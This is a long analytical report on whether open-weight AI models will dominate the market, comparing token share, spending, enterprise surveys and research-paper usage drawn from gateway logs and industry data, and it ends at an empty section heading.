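# Will open-weight AI models dominate? Usage, capability, hardware costs and safety

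## What open weights are, and what it would mean for them to dominate

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's app or programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Llama, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, from Chinese developers, are families of open-weight models. Both kinds write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. They differ in who holds the parameters, and therefore in who can run the model, change it, charge for it or switch it off.

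### Weights, training, inference and tokens

Those numbers are the weights, also called parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and gradually adjusts billions or trillions of these dials until the model predicts text well. Their final settings, stored in a set of files, hold most of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's description page, *Kimi K3*. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory.

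Running the finished model is called inference. A program first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model uses these tokens and its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next (K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A long answer takes thousands of repetitions, and each uses computing time, which is why companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. At release, K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer cost 4.5 cents.

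Outsiders need slightly more than the weights to do all this on their own machines. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) count a model as open-weight only if its developer also provides the tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces), a full description of its architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Developers of open-weight models normally publish these together.

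### Three ways to use a model

A closed API sends the user's text to computers controlled by the model's owner and returns an answer. In discussing whether scientists can rely on these answers, Michaelov and colleagues point out that the service contains more than a language model. The owner may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components, and outsiders cannot tell which component produced a given behaviour. The owner can also change any part of the service. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison, because neither version is still available.

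A hosted open model is an open-weight model that a company runs on its own hardware and sells by the token. The host may be the developer or a company that had no part in training the model. A market for hosting a model can form quickly, as it did for Moonshot's K3. Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It published the weights on 27 July. Willison found seven providers already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many different models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had predicted roughly this, telling Scientific American that a developer short of chips can publish its weights and let other companies serve the model on theirs.

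For the customer, using a hosted open model is much like using a closed one, with an account, an access key and a monthly bill. Moonshot accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a programmer can switch with few changes. The difference is that a customer who dislikes the host's price or privacy terms can take the same model to another host, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies already in circulation. However, hosts choose their own hardware and software, and some store the weights with fewer bits to save memory, a step called quantisation. Michaelov and colleagues warn that such details can alter a model's behaviour.

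Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on hardware one owns or rents. In the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, the company's technology chief, describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. K3, by contrast, needs data-centre servers. Self-hosters keep their data on machines they control and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. But they also pay for those machines when they are idle.

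The word "open" refers to who may have a copy of the weights, and gives very little indication of where the model runs. If open-weight models came to dominate, most people might still pay by the token to use them over the internet, on computers in somebody else's data centre.

### Open weights and open-source AI

Politicians, journalists and developers often call all of these models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a stricter test. Under its Open Source AI Definition, whose version 1.0 dates from 2024, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must publish three things:

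- the parameters;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item lets a developer hold back data that it cannot lawfully share, such as patient records, provided it describes the data in detail, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. People often take the item to mean the training data itself. Young (2026) describes it that way in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, and mentions developers who doubt that anyone could distribute such enormous datasets. The Open Source Initiative argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to the few fields where all the data is free to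 copy. Opponents reply that without the data nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model. The organisation reopened the argument in November with the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

Even the looser requirement rules out nearly every well-known model. When volunteers tested existing systems against the definition, five passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Research groups built the first four. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, all from companies, failed because they had missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. Mozilla did the same check on sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data information the definition requires. Fully open models exist (Krikorian mentions a Swiss public consortium that published its weights, data and training code), but they are not the ones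 competing with closed models for customers.

A company that downloads K3 can run, test and fine-tune it, but cannot rebuild it or check what Moonshot trained it on. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine. But the weights matter most to which models people will use, since they are enough to run a model without its developer's help.

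Open-weight models also differ in their licences. Some developers release weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard software licences that permit almost any use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have an OSI-approved licence of this kind, though that alone does not make them open-source AI. Other developers write their own terms. For K2, in July 2025, Moonshot asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name. For K3, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Moonshot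 therefore keeps some control over who may host K3 at scale, but none over a laboratory that downloads it for research.

The legal position of smaller models is often unclear. In the sample of releases that *Open Source AI Discovery* examined, Apache 2.0 and MIT together covered 28% of models, while 58% had an "unknown" licence. The Linux Foundation has tried to reduce this uncertainty with a permissive licence written for models. By August 2026, OpenMDW (2026) counted 48 groups of releases under it, and the chipmaker Nvidia had promised to use it for several model families. Restrictive terms are also hard to enforce once the files have been released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. This report therefore counts a model as open-weight if outsiders can download and run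 it, whatever its licence permits.

Whether a model meets that last condition depends on the date. K3 was closed for about its first ten days, with a promise that the weights would be released, and some rankings list models as open before their promised weights are available.

### From Llama to Kimi

Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models by releasing Llama's weights and the code to run them on 24 February 2023, though the Open Source Initiative regarded the terms as a ban on commercial reuse. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and drew worldwide attention to China's open-weight developers. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss family in August 2025 but kept its most capable systems closed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, and in the company's own tests it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5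 and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 27 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its top score, 58, to Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro highest among open-weight models, at 46, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. By 3 December, Raschka (2026) had included K3.1 Pro in a comparison of open-weight releases in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which placed it 93 days behind the closed frontier.

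### Five meanings of "dominate"

People who predict that open-weight models will win, or lose, frequently have different contests in mind. At least five are worth keeping apart.

Open-weight models could dominate by processing **most tokens**. Their token share, the fraction of all processed text that goes through them, follows the volume of work fairly closely, but it counts a token from a tiny model that sorts emails the same as one from a huge model that checks a proof. It also rises when open-weight models write out long reasoning. Any published figure leaves out much of self-hosting, because nobody outside a company sees the tokens it processes on its own servers.

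**Most spending.** Spend share is the fraction of all money paid for model use that is spent on open models. It gives some idea of what customers think the output is worth and who can pay to train the next model. But when customers use a hosted open model, their money goes to the host, which may owe the developer nothing. Self-hosting costs appear in server and staff budgets, so a count of payments for tokens will miss them.

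**Most organisations.** Each organisation counts once, whether it uses a model for one experiment or for all its customer service. Many use both open and closed models, so the two shares can add up to well over 100%.

Open-weight models could dominate by having the **most ordinary users**, meaning people whose everyday assistant runs on one. Most users have probably never chosen a model. They use whichever one their app runs on, so the maker of a popular app can move millions of people between open and closed models in an afternoon.

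Open-weight models would dominate in **capability** if the best of them outperformed the best closed model on the same tests, regardless of how many people used either.

A hypothetical market shows how much these measures can differ. In one month, open-weight models process 60 trillion tokens at an average price of $0.50 per million, and closed models process 40 trillion at $5 per million. The market has 1,000 organisations, each using open-weight models, closed models or both, and 50 million people with an everyday assistant.

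| Measure | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60 trillion (60%) | 40 trillion (40%) |
| Spending | $30 million (13%) | $200 million (87%) |
| Organisations using at least one | 700 (70%) | 900 (90%) |
| People whose assistant runs on one | 5 million (10%) | 45 million (90%) |
| Best score on a 100-point test | 50 | 60 |

In this hypothetical market, open-weight models lead on tokens but trail on every other measure. One could truthfully report either that they handle most of the world's AI work or that they earn about an eighth of the money. This could happen if a few firms ran enormous volumes of routine documents through cheap open models while the public chatted with closed ones. In the real market, open models' share of tokens also exceeds their share of revenue, at 20% and 4% respectively in the Mozilla figures that the Open Source Initiative quotes.

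The gap between the first two rows comes entirely from price. If open-weight models have a fraction *t* of the tokens, and a closed token costs *r* times as much as an open one, the open-weight share of spending is *t* / (*t* + *r*(1 − *t*)). With closed tokens ten times as expensive, open-weight models would need about 91% of all tokens to account for half of spending. The share of spending can also change when usage doesn't. If the closed companies in the example halved their prices, the open-weight share would rise from 13% to 23%.

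The measure that matters depends on the question. The number of tokens and the size of the models that process them determine how many chips inference needs. Spending affects whether developers can afford to keep training models they give away. A government worried about misuse will look first at capability, since one very strong model that anyone can download might be dangerous even with almost no market share.

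## What usage logs show about tokens and spending

Gateways bill by the token, so they log which model handled each request. These logs are the best public evidence of how much open-weight models are used, because they record what customers ran rather than what they remember or intend. By autumn 2026, open-weight models were processing more than 70% of tokens on two gateways, OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway, and about 31% on a third, owned by the data-software company Databricks. Their share of spending was far smaller on Vercel, the only gateway with a published breakdown. The three gateways handle only part of the market, and their customers probably switch models more readily than most.

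### OpenRouter: from a third of tokens to seven tenths

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. The team, from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did not see what users wrote. Each record gave the time, the model, the provider and the number of input and output tokens, which the team totalled by week from November 2024 to November 2025. It counted a model as open if its weights were publicly available. To learn what people used the models for, it relied on an automatic classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts. Those prompts come from customers who share data in return for a discount, so the sample may over-represent people who care about price.

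Over that year, closed models from outside China processed 70% of tokens on average. Open-weight models grew to about a third of tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models accounted for much of that growth, rising from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Usage jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and it stayed up after the first weeks, which suggests that people were doing more than trying them out. Roleplay (interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters) made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming 15–20%. Closed models still did most of the coding. The study concluded that the market had reached an equilibrium, with open-weight models at roughly 30%.

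That equilibrium had ended by July 2026, when Chinese open-weight models alone had more than half of OpenRouter's usage, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. The platform's five most-used models that month were all Chinese and open-weight, each from a different company, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The latest figure for all open-weight models is from November, when Hugging Face, a large site for sharing model weights, announced a partnership with OpenRouter. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written digest of the announcement, puts the open share at 71.7% of tokens, up from 26.8% a year earlier.

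The total was growing very fast at the same time. OpenRouter processed 127 trillion tokens in the week of 7 to 13 September, more than the whole 2025 study covered, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). For the week to 22 November, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the total at 210 trillion. The leading Chinese models processed 111 trillion of these, or 53%. (The Chinese share and the open-weight share overlap heavily but are different things, since some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are American.)

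A single model can shift the open-weight share by several points in a week. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* placed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 first with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, six times as many as the runner-up, another version of the same model. Its volume had still fallen by 28%, or about 30 trillion tokens. If OpenRouter handles 210 trillion tokens a week and 72% go to open-weight models, a loss of that size would by itself cut the open-weight share to 67%. In the November week, the leading Chinese models' volume fell by 6.7% while the platform's total rose by 8.2%, which cut their share from about 61% to 53% in seven days. A change of five or ten points from one week to the next is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

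Token share also includes some free usage. Dataconomy noted that free access through Cline and another developer tool pushed up the OpenRouter token count of M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

### Vercel's monthly index

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, publishes a monthly index of tokens and spending on its AI gateway. The first edition, *AI Gateway production index*, drew on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. The gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, considerably fewer than OpenRouter, but its customers mostly run finished applications. The last column of the table shows the average price of an open-weight token divided by that of a closed one.

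| Month of use, 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of an open-weight token (closed = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11%, later revised to 13% | under 4% | – |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 0.10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 0.17 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 0.13 |
| September | over 70% | – | – |

The April and June token shares come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) and Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) give the same two shares for August. The last row comes from heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), which reported on 19 October that the share had passed 70% for the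 first time. Each index covers the previous month, so this should be September's figure. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that daily readings rose from 28.4% on 24 June to a record 62% on 22 August.

Nearly all of the early rise in open-weight usage came from DeepSeek, which had less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April. After it released its V4 models, its share reached 17% in May, according to Plushcap's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*. That share grew to 22.6% in June and about a quarter in July. Google's share fell from nearly 40% in April to 10.7% in July, and Vercel found that most of the token share Google lost in July went to DeepSeek. Up to that point, the rise was largely customers replacing Google's cheap closed model with DeepSeek's cheaper open one, rather than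 a general move to open weights.

The gateway's total volume grew by 59% in July. If the closed models' share fell from 71% to 64% that month, they still processed about 43% more tokens than in June, while open-weight tokens roughly doubled.

Vercel's index counts traffic as open-weight only when it goes to one of four developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. If a customer runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on another company's servers, or uses Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss, those tokens don't count toward the open-weight share. Vercel calls the method conservative, and for tokens it probably is. But because the rule classifies traffic by company, K3 counted as open-weight even before Moonshot released its weights.

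Vercel estimates spending by pricing each request at the model developer's list price, since many teams bring their own access keys and pay the developer directly. If large customers negotiate discounts with OpenAI or Anthropic, closed models' true share of spending is somewhat lower than the index shows. Vercel also revises its past figures, as it did with April's share.

### An eighth of the price, on average

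In August, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens but only 14% of spending, so the average open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as the average closed one. If customers had bought 100 tokens for $100 in total, they would have paid $14 for 56 open-weight tokens, or $0.25 each, and $86 for 44 closed tokens, or about $1.95 each. If that price ratio still held in September, open-weight models' 70% share of tokens would correspond to about 23% of spending.

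The two averages cover different work on very different models, so the difference between them doesn't show how much a given job would save by moving to an open-weight model. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token, while K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much as V4 Flash. The ratio in the table rose from a tenth to a sixth, then fell to an eighth, within three months. The changing mix of models can explain much of that movement, even if no developer changed its prices.

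The average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August, yet the average closed token seems to have become about 5% more expensive. In July a closed token cost 91.4/64, or 1.43, times the gateway's average. In August it cost 1.95 times the new, lower average, which is 1.50 times July's average. This comparison assumes that Vercel has not since revised July's figures. The rise is likely another effect of mix, as customers moved their cheapest closed work to open-weight models and kept the more expensive work on closed ones.

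### The work that kept its money with closed models

Anthropic received 65% of the gateway's spending in July while processing 30% of the tokens. In August, when open-weight models first processed a majority of tokens, it still received 64% of spending. Its share of spending has stayed at about 60% or higher since December, even in June, when a US government order kept its new Claude Fable 5 offline for most of the month.

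Coding agents, programs that write and test code over many steps, are the gateway's largest use by tokens. In July, Anthropic, whose models are closed, took more than 80% of the money spent on coding agents, while DeepSeek's open-weight models processed nearly a third of the tokens. One plausible reason is that a coding job contains many easy steps, such as summarising a file or choosing the next tool, which teams can send to a cheap model while using Claude for the hard ones. Large customers are set up to do this. In April, teams with more than ten million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 different models.

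Back-office agents, which handle internal business processes, rely even more on closed models. Anthropic had 71% of their tokens and 87% of their spending in April. Vercel argues that customers pay more per token where wrong answers do more harm, such as causing legal or financial trouble. The April figures fit this poorly, because back-office agents accounted for 15% of the gateway's tokens but only 6% of its spending. The June figures fit well, at 5% of tokens and 14% of spending. Such a large reversal in two months may partly reflect how Vercel categorizes requests, so the theory needs better evidence. It is consistent with usage in consumer apps, where errors do little harm and Anthropic had only 7% of tokens. DeepSeek's share of personal-assistant tokens more than tripled in July.

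Until July, open-weight models handled a large volume of tokens but accounted for almost none of the spending. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 then helped more than double open-weight models' share of spending in a month. Moonshot and Z.ai, which make those two models, accounted for more than 90% of the growth. Moonshot's share quadrupled to 2.3% of all spending on the gateway.

Both developers built their models for long agent tasks, and customers used them for such tasks. A K3 request consumed about twelve times as many tokens as a request to its predecessor, K2.5. By the end of July, K3's requests were as large as those to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's top-earning model on the gateway. Most of K3's traffic was new to Moonshot, since use of older Kimi models fell only slightly. GLM 5.2, priced at roughly a fifth of Opus 4.8, saw its daily volume grow about fiftyfold in the two weeks after its June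 release. Price also raised spending on both models, since a token on either costs more than eleven times as much as a DeepSeek token.

Open-weight models may struggle to dominate both token volume and spending, because they gained most of their volume at extremely low prices and their first noticeable revenue at much higher ones. A developer that raises its prices to earn more also gives customers a reason to leave. Leaving is easy, since changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Of the teams that ran more than ten million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix between the two months.

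### Databricks' business customers

Databricks began publishing its own index in November 2026. It counts open-weight models by name, including Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and Gemma, so its definition is broader than Vercel's, yet its open share is much lower. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), that share rose from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% in early November among more than 10,000 organisations. The comparison covers only models that Databricks hosts, not requests that customers route to outside providers.

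The rise stopped in the autumn. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, whose analysis Le Monde Informatique cites, puts the peak at about 33% in September, followed by a plateau around 31% while OpenAI cut its prices heavily. The cuts could plausibly explain the plateau, since customers who switched to save money can switch back for the same reason, but the timing doesn't prove it.

The gap between roughly 31% and more than 70% probably has more to do with who uses each gateway than with how each one counts usage. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes the typical OpenRouter customer as a developer looking for the cheapest useful model from a large selection. Databricks sells to companies that already keep their data with it. If a firm's choice of gateway depends on how much it cares about price, no gateway's open-weight share is a good estimate for firms in general.

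### How much of the market the gateways see

OpenRouter's data cover only requests sent through its gateway, so they leave out use of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps and by companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This makes it hard to accept *State of AI*'s description of OpenRouter as a representative view of how people use language models. *Model release exhaustion*, an analysis of OpenRouter's rankings from August 2026, acknowledges that the rankings exclude this traffic and that the data are biased as a result.

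In October 2025, Google said its products were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, thirteen times the 100 trillion in the OpenRouter study's entire dataset. Google's total includes automatic summaries in search results, among other things, so it is not a count of deliberate requests. OpenAI's figure from the same month is a closer match because it covers only the API, which was processing six billion tokens a minute. At that rate, it would reach 100 trillion in under twelve days.

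Spending shows a similar pattern. According to Sacra, OpenRouter takes a fee of roughly 5% of what customers spend on tokens. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue in mid-2025 was $5 million a year, which implies that customers were spending about $100 million a year through it. In August 2025 Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, about fifty times as much.

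OpenRouter has grown much larger since then. Asplund estimates its revenue at $140 million a year in July 2026, which implies about $2.8 billion of customer spending at a 5% fee. *Model release exhaustion* puts the average price on OpenRouter at about $0.50 per million tokens in August. The 127 trillion tokens of a September week would cost $64 million at that price, or roughly $3.3 billion over a year, which is similar to the estimate from revenue. By November the platform was processing around 900 trillion tokens a month, not far below Google's total of a year earlier. Gateways are no longer a negligible part of the market, although the big closed developers will have grown as well.

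Suppose gateways process a tenth of the world's tokens and open-weight models have 72% of that tenth. For open-weight models to process half of all tokens, they would also need about 48% of the other nine tenths. A large part of that remainder is ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their owners' APIs, which run on closed models. The finance company Ramp tracks its business customers' spending on AI. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) used Ramp's August data to report that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated, with "at least a minor shift" towards open-weight models.

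The gateways also miss a lot of open-weight use. Their logs exclude DeepSeek's own app and everything that people run on their own machines. The OpenRouter study found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share among open-weight models. In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla set up to build AI tools, objected that people run these models on laptops and ordinary graphics cards, for jobs like translation or processing private files, and that none of this use reaches OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge in the OpenRouter study that total use of small models may have grown even as their share on the platform fell.

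Mozilla.ai is right about the direction of the error but has no estimate of its size. It also has an interest in the matter, because it offers a tool for tracking local use. The models run locally are small, so even a very large number of tokens would take little computing, and local use involves no payments to a developer.

A more serious gap in the data is usage on the big cloud platforms and by companies that run large open-weight models on rented servers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who compiles data on open models, uses the hosting companies Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI as indicators because their business depends heavily on open-weight models. Amazon and Microsoft probably host a great deal of open-weight inference too, but Lambert has not seen either break down usage by type of model. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all existing measurements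 of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and lists as an open question whether the market is negligible compared with OpenAI and Anthropic.

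## What surveys of developers and companies show

Gateway logs cover only the customers of a few gateways, while surveys also include people who buy directly from a developer or run models on their own machines. The survey results seem at first to contradict each other. In one large survey, more developers used open models than closed ones, but a widely quoted estimate attributes 88% of US businesses' model use to three companies known mainly for closed models.

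### Open models lead in use and trail in production

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These three groups make up the whole sample, so the percentages describe only developers who had already picked a model. Open models' share was highest in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89% in each. Closed models led only in South America and Western Europe.

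Developers who reported using a model may only have experimented with it, so the production figures matter more. Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Since 79% of all respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, about 40% of respondents had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one.

Most of the 12-point gap seems to come from large companies. SlashData split the production rates by company size for the 954 professional developers in the sample. For closed models, the rate rose from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000. For open models, it stayed between 53% and 57%. The gap was therefore close to zero at small businesses and at least 16 points at the largest.

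Mozilla also published the obstacles that 1,411 respondents reported with open models. Respondents could name several.

| Obstacle | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or compute costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Ongoing maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty comparing models | 18% |
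| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Difficulty integrating with existing systems | 18% |
| Poor documentation or learning resources | 17% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Cost is the most commonly named blocker, but its lead over security could be chance, because sampling error on a question like this is about two points either way. The order also varies by region more than Mozilla suggests with its heading that every region names the same blockers. In South Asia 39% named security, privacy or compliance, while in Western Europe maintenance and deployment both ranked above cost.

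SlashData concludes that the problem is tooling, not money, because large companies could pay for more staff or servers, yet their production rates for open models are no higher than those of smaller companies. Some evidence supports this: people who gave up on open models named operational problems more often than those who stayed, while both groups complained about cost and compliance at similar rates. Users of open models may complain about high costs but tolerate them.

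The flat line could instead reflect large companies' purchasing rules. These are often strict, and closed providers include the required security certifications and data guarantees in what they sell. If so, better tools would help less than SlashData expects. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and builds tools for it, so it has an interest in blaming missing tools. The production gap doesn't help its case, so that figure is easier to trust.

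A company that buys a hosted open model leaves much of the maintenance and scaling to the host, so Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting.

### Where the 88% comes from

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (September 2026), Hrant Kostanyan cited a figure from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' production API use. Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, argued that businesses therefore depend dangerously on a few suppliers.

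The figure was nine months old by then. It comes from *2025*, Menlo's yearly report on generative AI in business (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). An outside research firm surveyed 495 US decision-makers between 7 and 25 November 2025, all at companies already using AI. They estimated what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and checked the results against published revenues where it could. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a total of 88%. Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers shared the rest.

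Tully and colleagues call the 88% "usage" in the main text, but they define the shares in a note as approximate dollars. The figure is therefore an estimate of spending, based on executives' impressions of their own workloads. Tully and colleagues also exclude payments for running models on services such as Amazon's cloud or Fireworks from their wider market total. If the model shares exclude these payments too, they leave out much of the money that companies spend on hosted open models.

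Menlo invests in Anthropic, which came first in Menlo's survey. Menlo's rival Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, which came first in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 executives at very large companies. These executives put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's figure. The gap could reflect differences in coverage rather than bias, because Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups, which use Claude heavily, whereas Menlo included start-ups' applications. Wang and colleagues also picked respondents from a vendor's database rather than at random, and warn that the sample may over-represent advanced users of AI.

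The two surveys differ on which lab is ahead, but neither is very encouraging for open-weight developers. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, more than a third of companies said they preferred closed models, a share that had risen steadily since March 2024. Executives gave as reasons the pace of improvement, their own lack of AI staff and data security, the last of which surprised Wang and colleagues.

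Anthropic, OpenAI and Google currently receive 95% of API spending (55%, 31% and 9% respectively), according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published on 3 November. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for the report in September. In their companies, open models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, the Chinese business journalist 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The 19% is far below the 70% or more on OpenRouter and Vercel.

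Falling prices explain how open models could gain a larger share of usage while their developers and hosts earned a smaller share of spending. A million tokens now cost about $0.13 on average from open models and about $0.70 from closed ones. Closed tokens are therefore more than five times as expensive, whereas in 2025 they were only about twice as expensive, based on that year's usage and spending shares.

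*美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that open-model use grew 22.5 times in a year, to about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, while closed-model use grew 12.1 times. At $0.13 per million tokens, that open-model use would cost about $4.5 billion a year. This rough estimate suggests that the open-model market is not negligible beside OpenAI and Anthropic, a question Lambert raised, but by the same arithmetic closed models bring in more than twenty times as much.

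Open models' progress also looks less steady over a longer period. Tully and colleagues reported that open models' share fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, after Meta's Llama stagnated, so the 2026 share is back at its 2024 level. The suppliers have changed almost completely. In 2025 Chinese models made up about a tenth of US companies' open-model use, and Llama was the most widely adopted open model. By September 2026, 89% of spending on open models went to Chinese models, including 61% to Moonshot's Kimi, and 7% went to Llama.

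### Which models scientists use

Research papers normally name the language models that researchers studied or used, so they provide a record that doesn't depend on survey answers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text papers for model names. Trained classifiers then separated papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned one, and removed statements disclosing ChatGPT's help with writing and similar chores. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

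About 60% of these papers used more than one model family, often to compare them. In the first half of 2026, open-weight families made up 59.3% of all model-family uses in such papers. A paper that tests GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen adds two open uses and two closed ones, whichever model performs best. The 59.3% therefore reflects which models researchers consider worth testing, and probably also how many open-weight families there are to test.

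Papers that rely on a single model family are a better guide to preference. Open-weight families together accounted for 44.0% of these papers in 2026. GPT's share had fallen from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%, so the open-weight families combined had only just reached about the same share as one closed family.

The recent growth came mainly from Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22.0% of papers that used only one model family in 2026, while Llama's share fell from 12.0% to 8.6% in a year. Among papers comparing several families, the share that included Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%, and the share that included Mistral, the main European family, fell from 20.6% to 12.1%.

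Dunivin then asked who was choosing the Chinese models. Among papers that used a single model family in 2026, 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family, against 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjustment for date and research field. For all other open-weight families, the shares were 15.0% for Chinese institutions and 18.5% for papers with no visible link to China. If researchers in China cared about openness itself, they should also have favoured Western open-weight models, but they did not. Dunivin concludes that scientists are moving towards particular suppliers, and that this has little to do with a commitment to open science.

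This evidence is persuasive about Chinese institutions, but papers with no observed link to China still contributed about 40% of the growth since 2023. Dunivin could establish an author's country for 77% of single-family papers overall but for only 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, so the comparison by country omits most of the papers behind the recent change.

### People, papers, tokens and dollars

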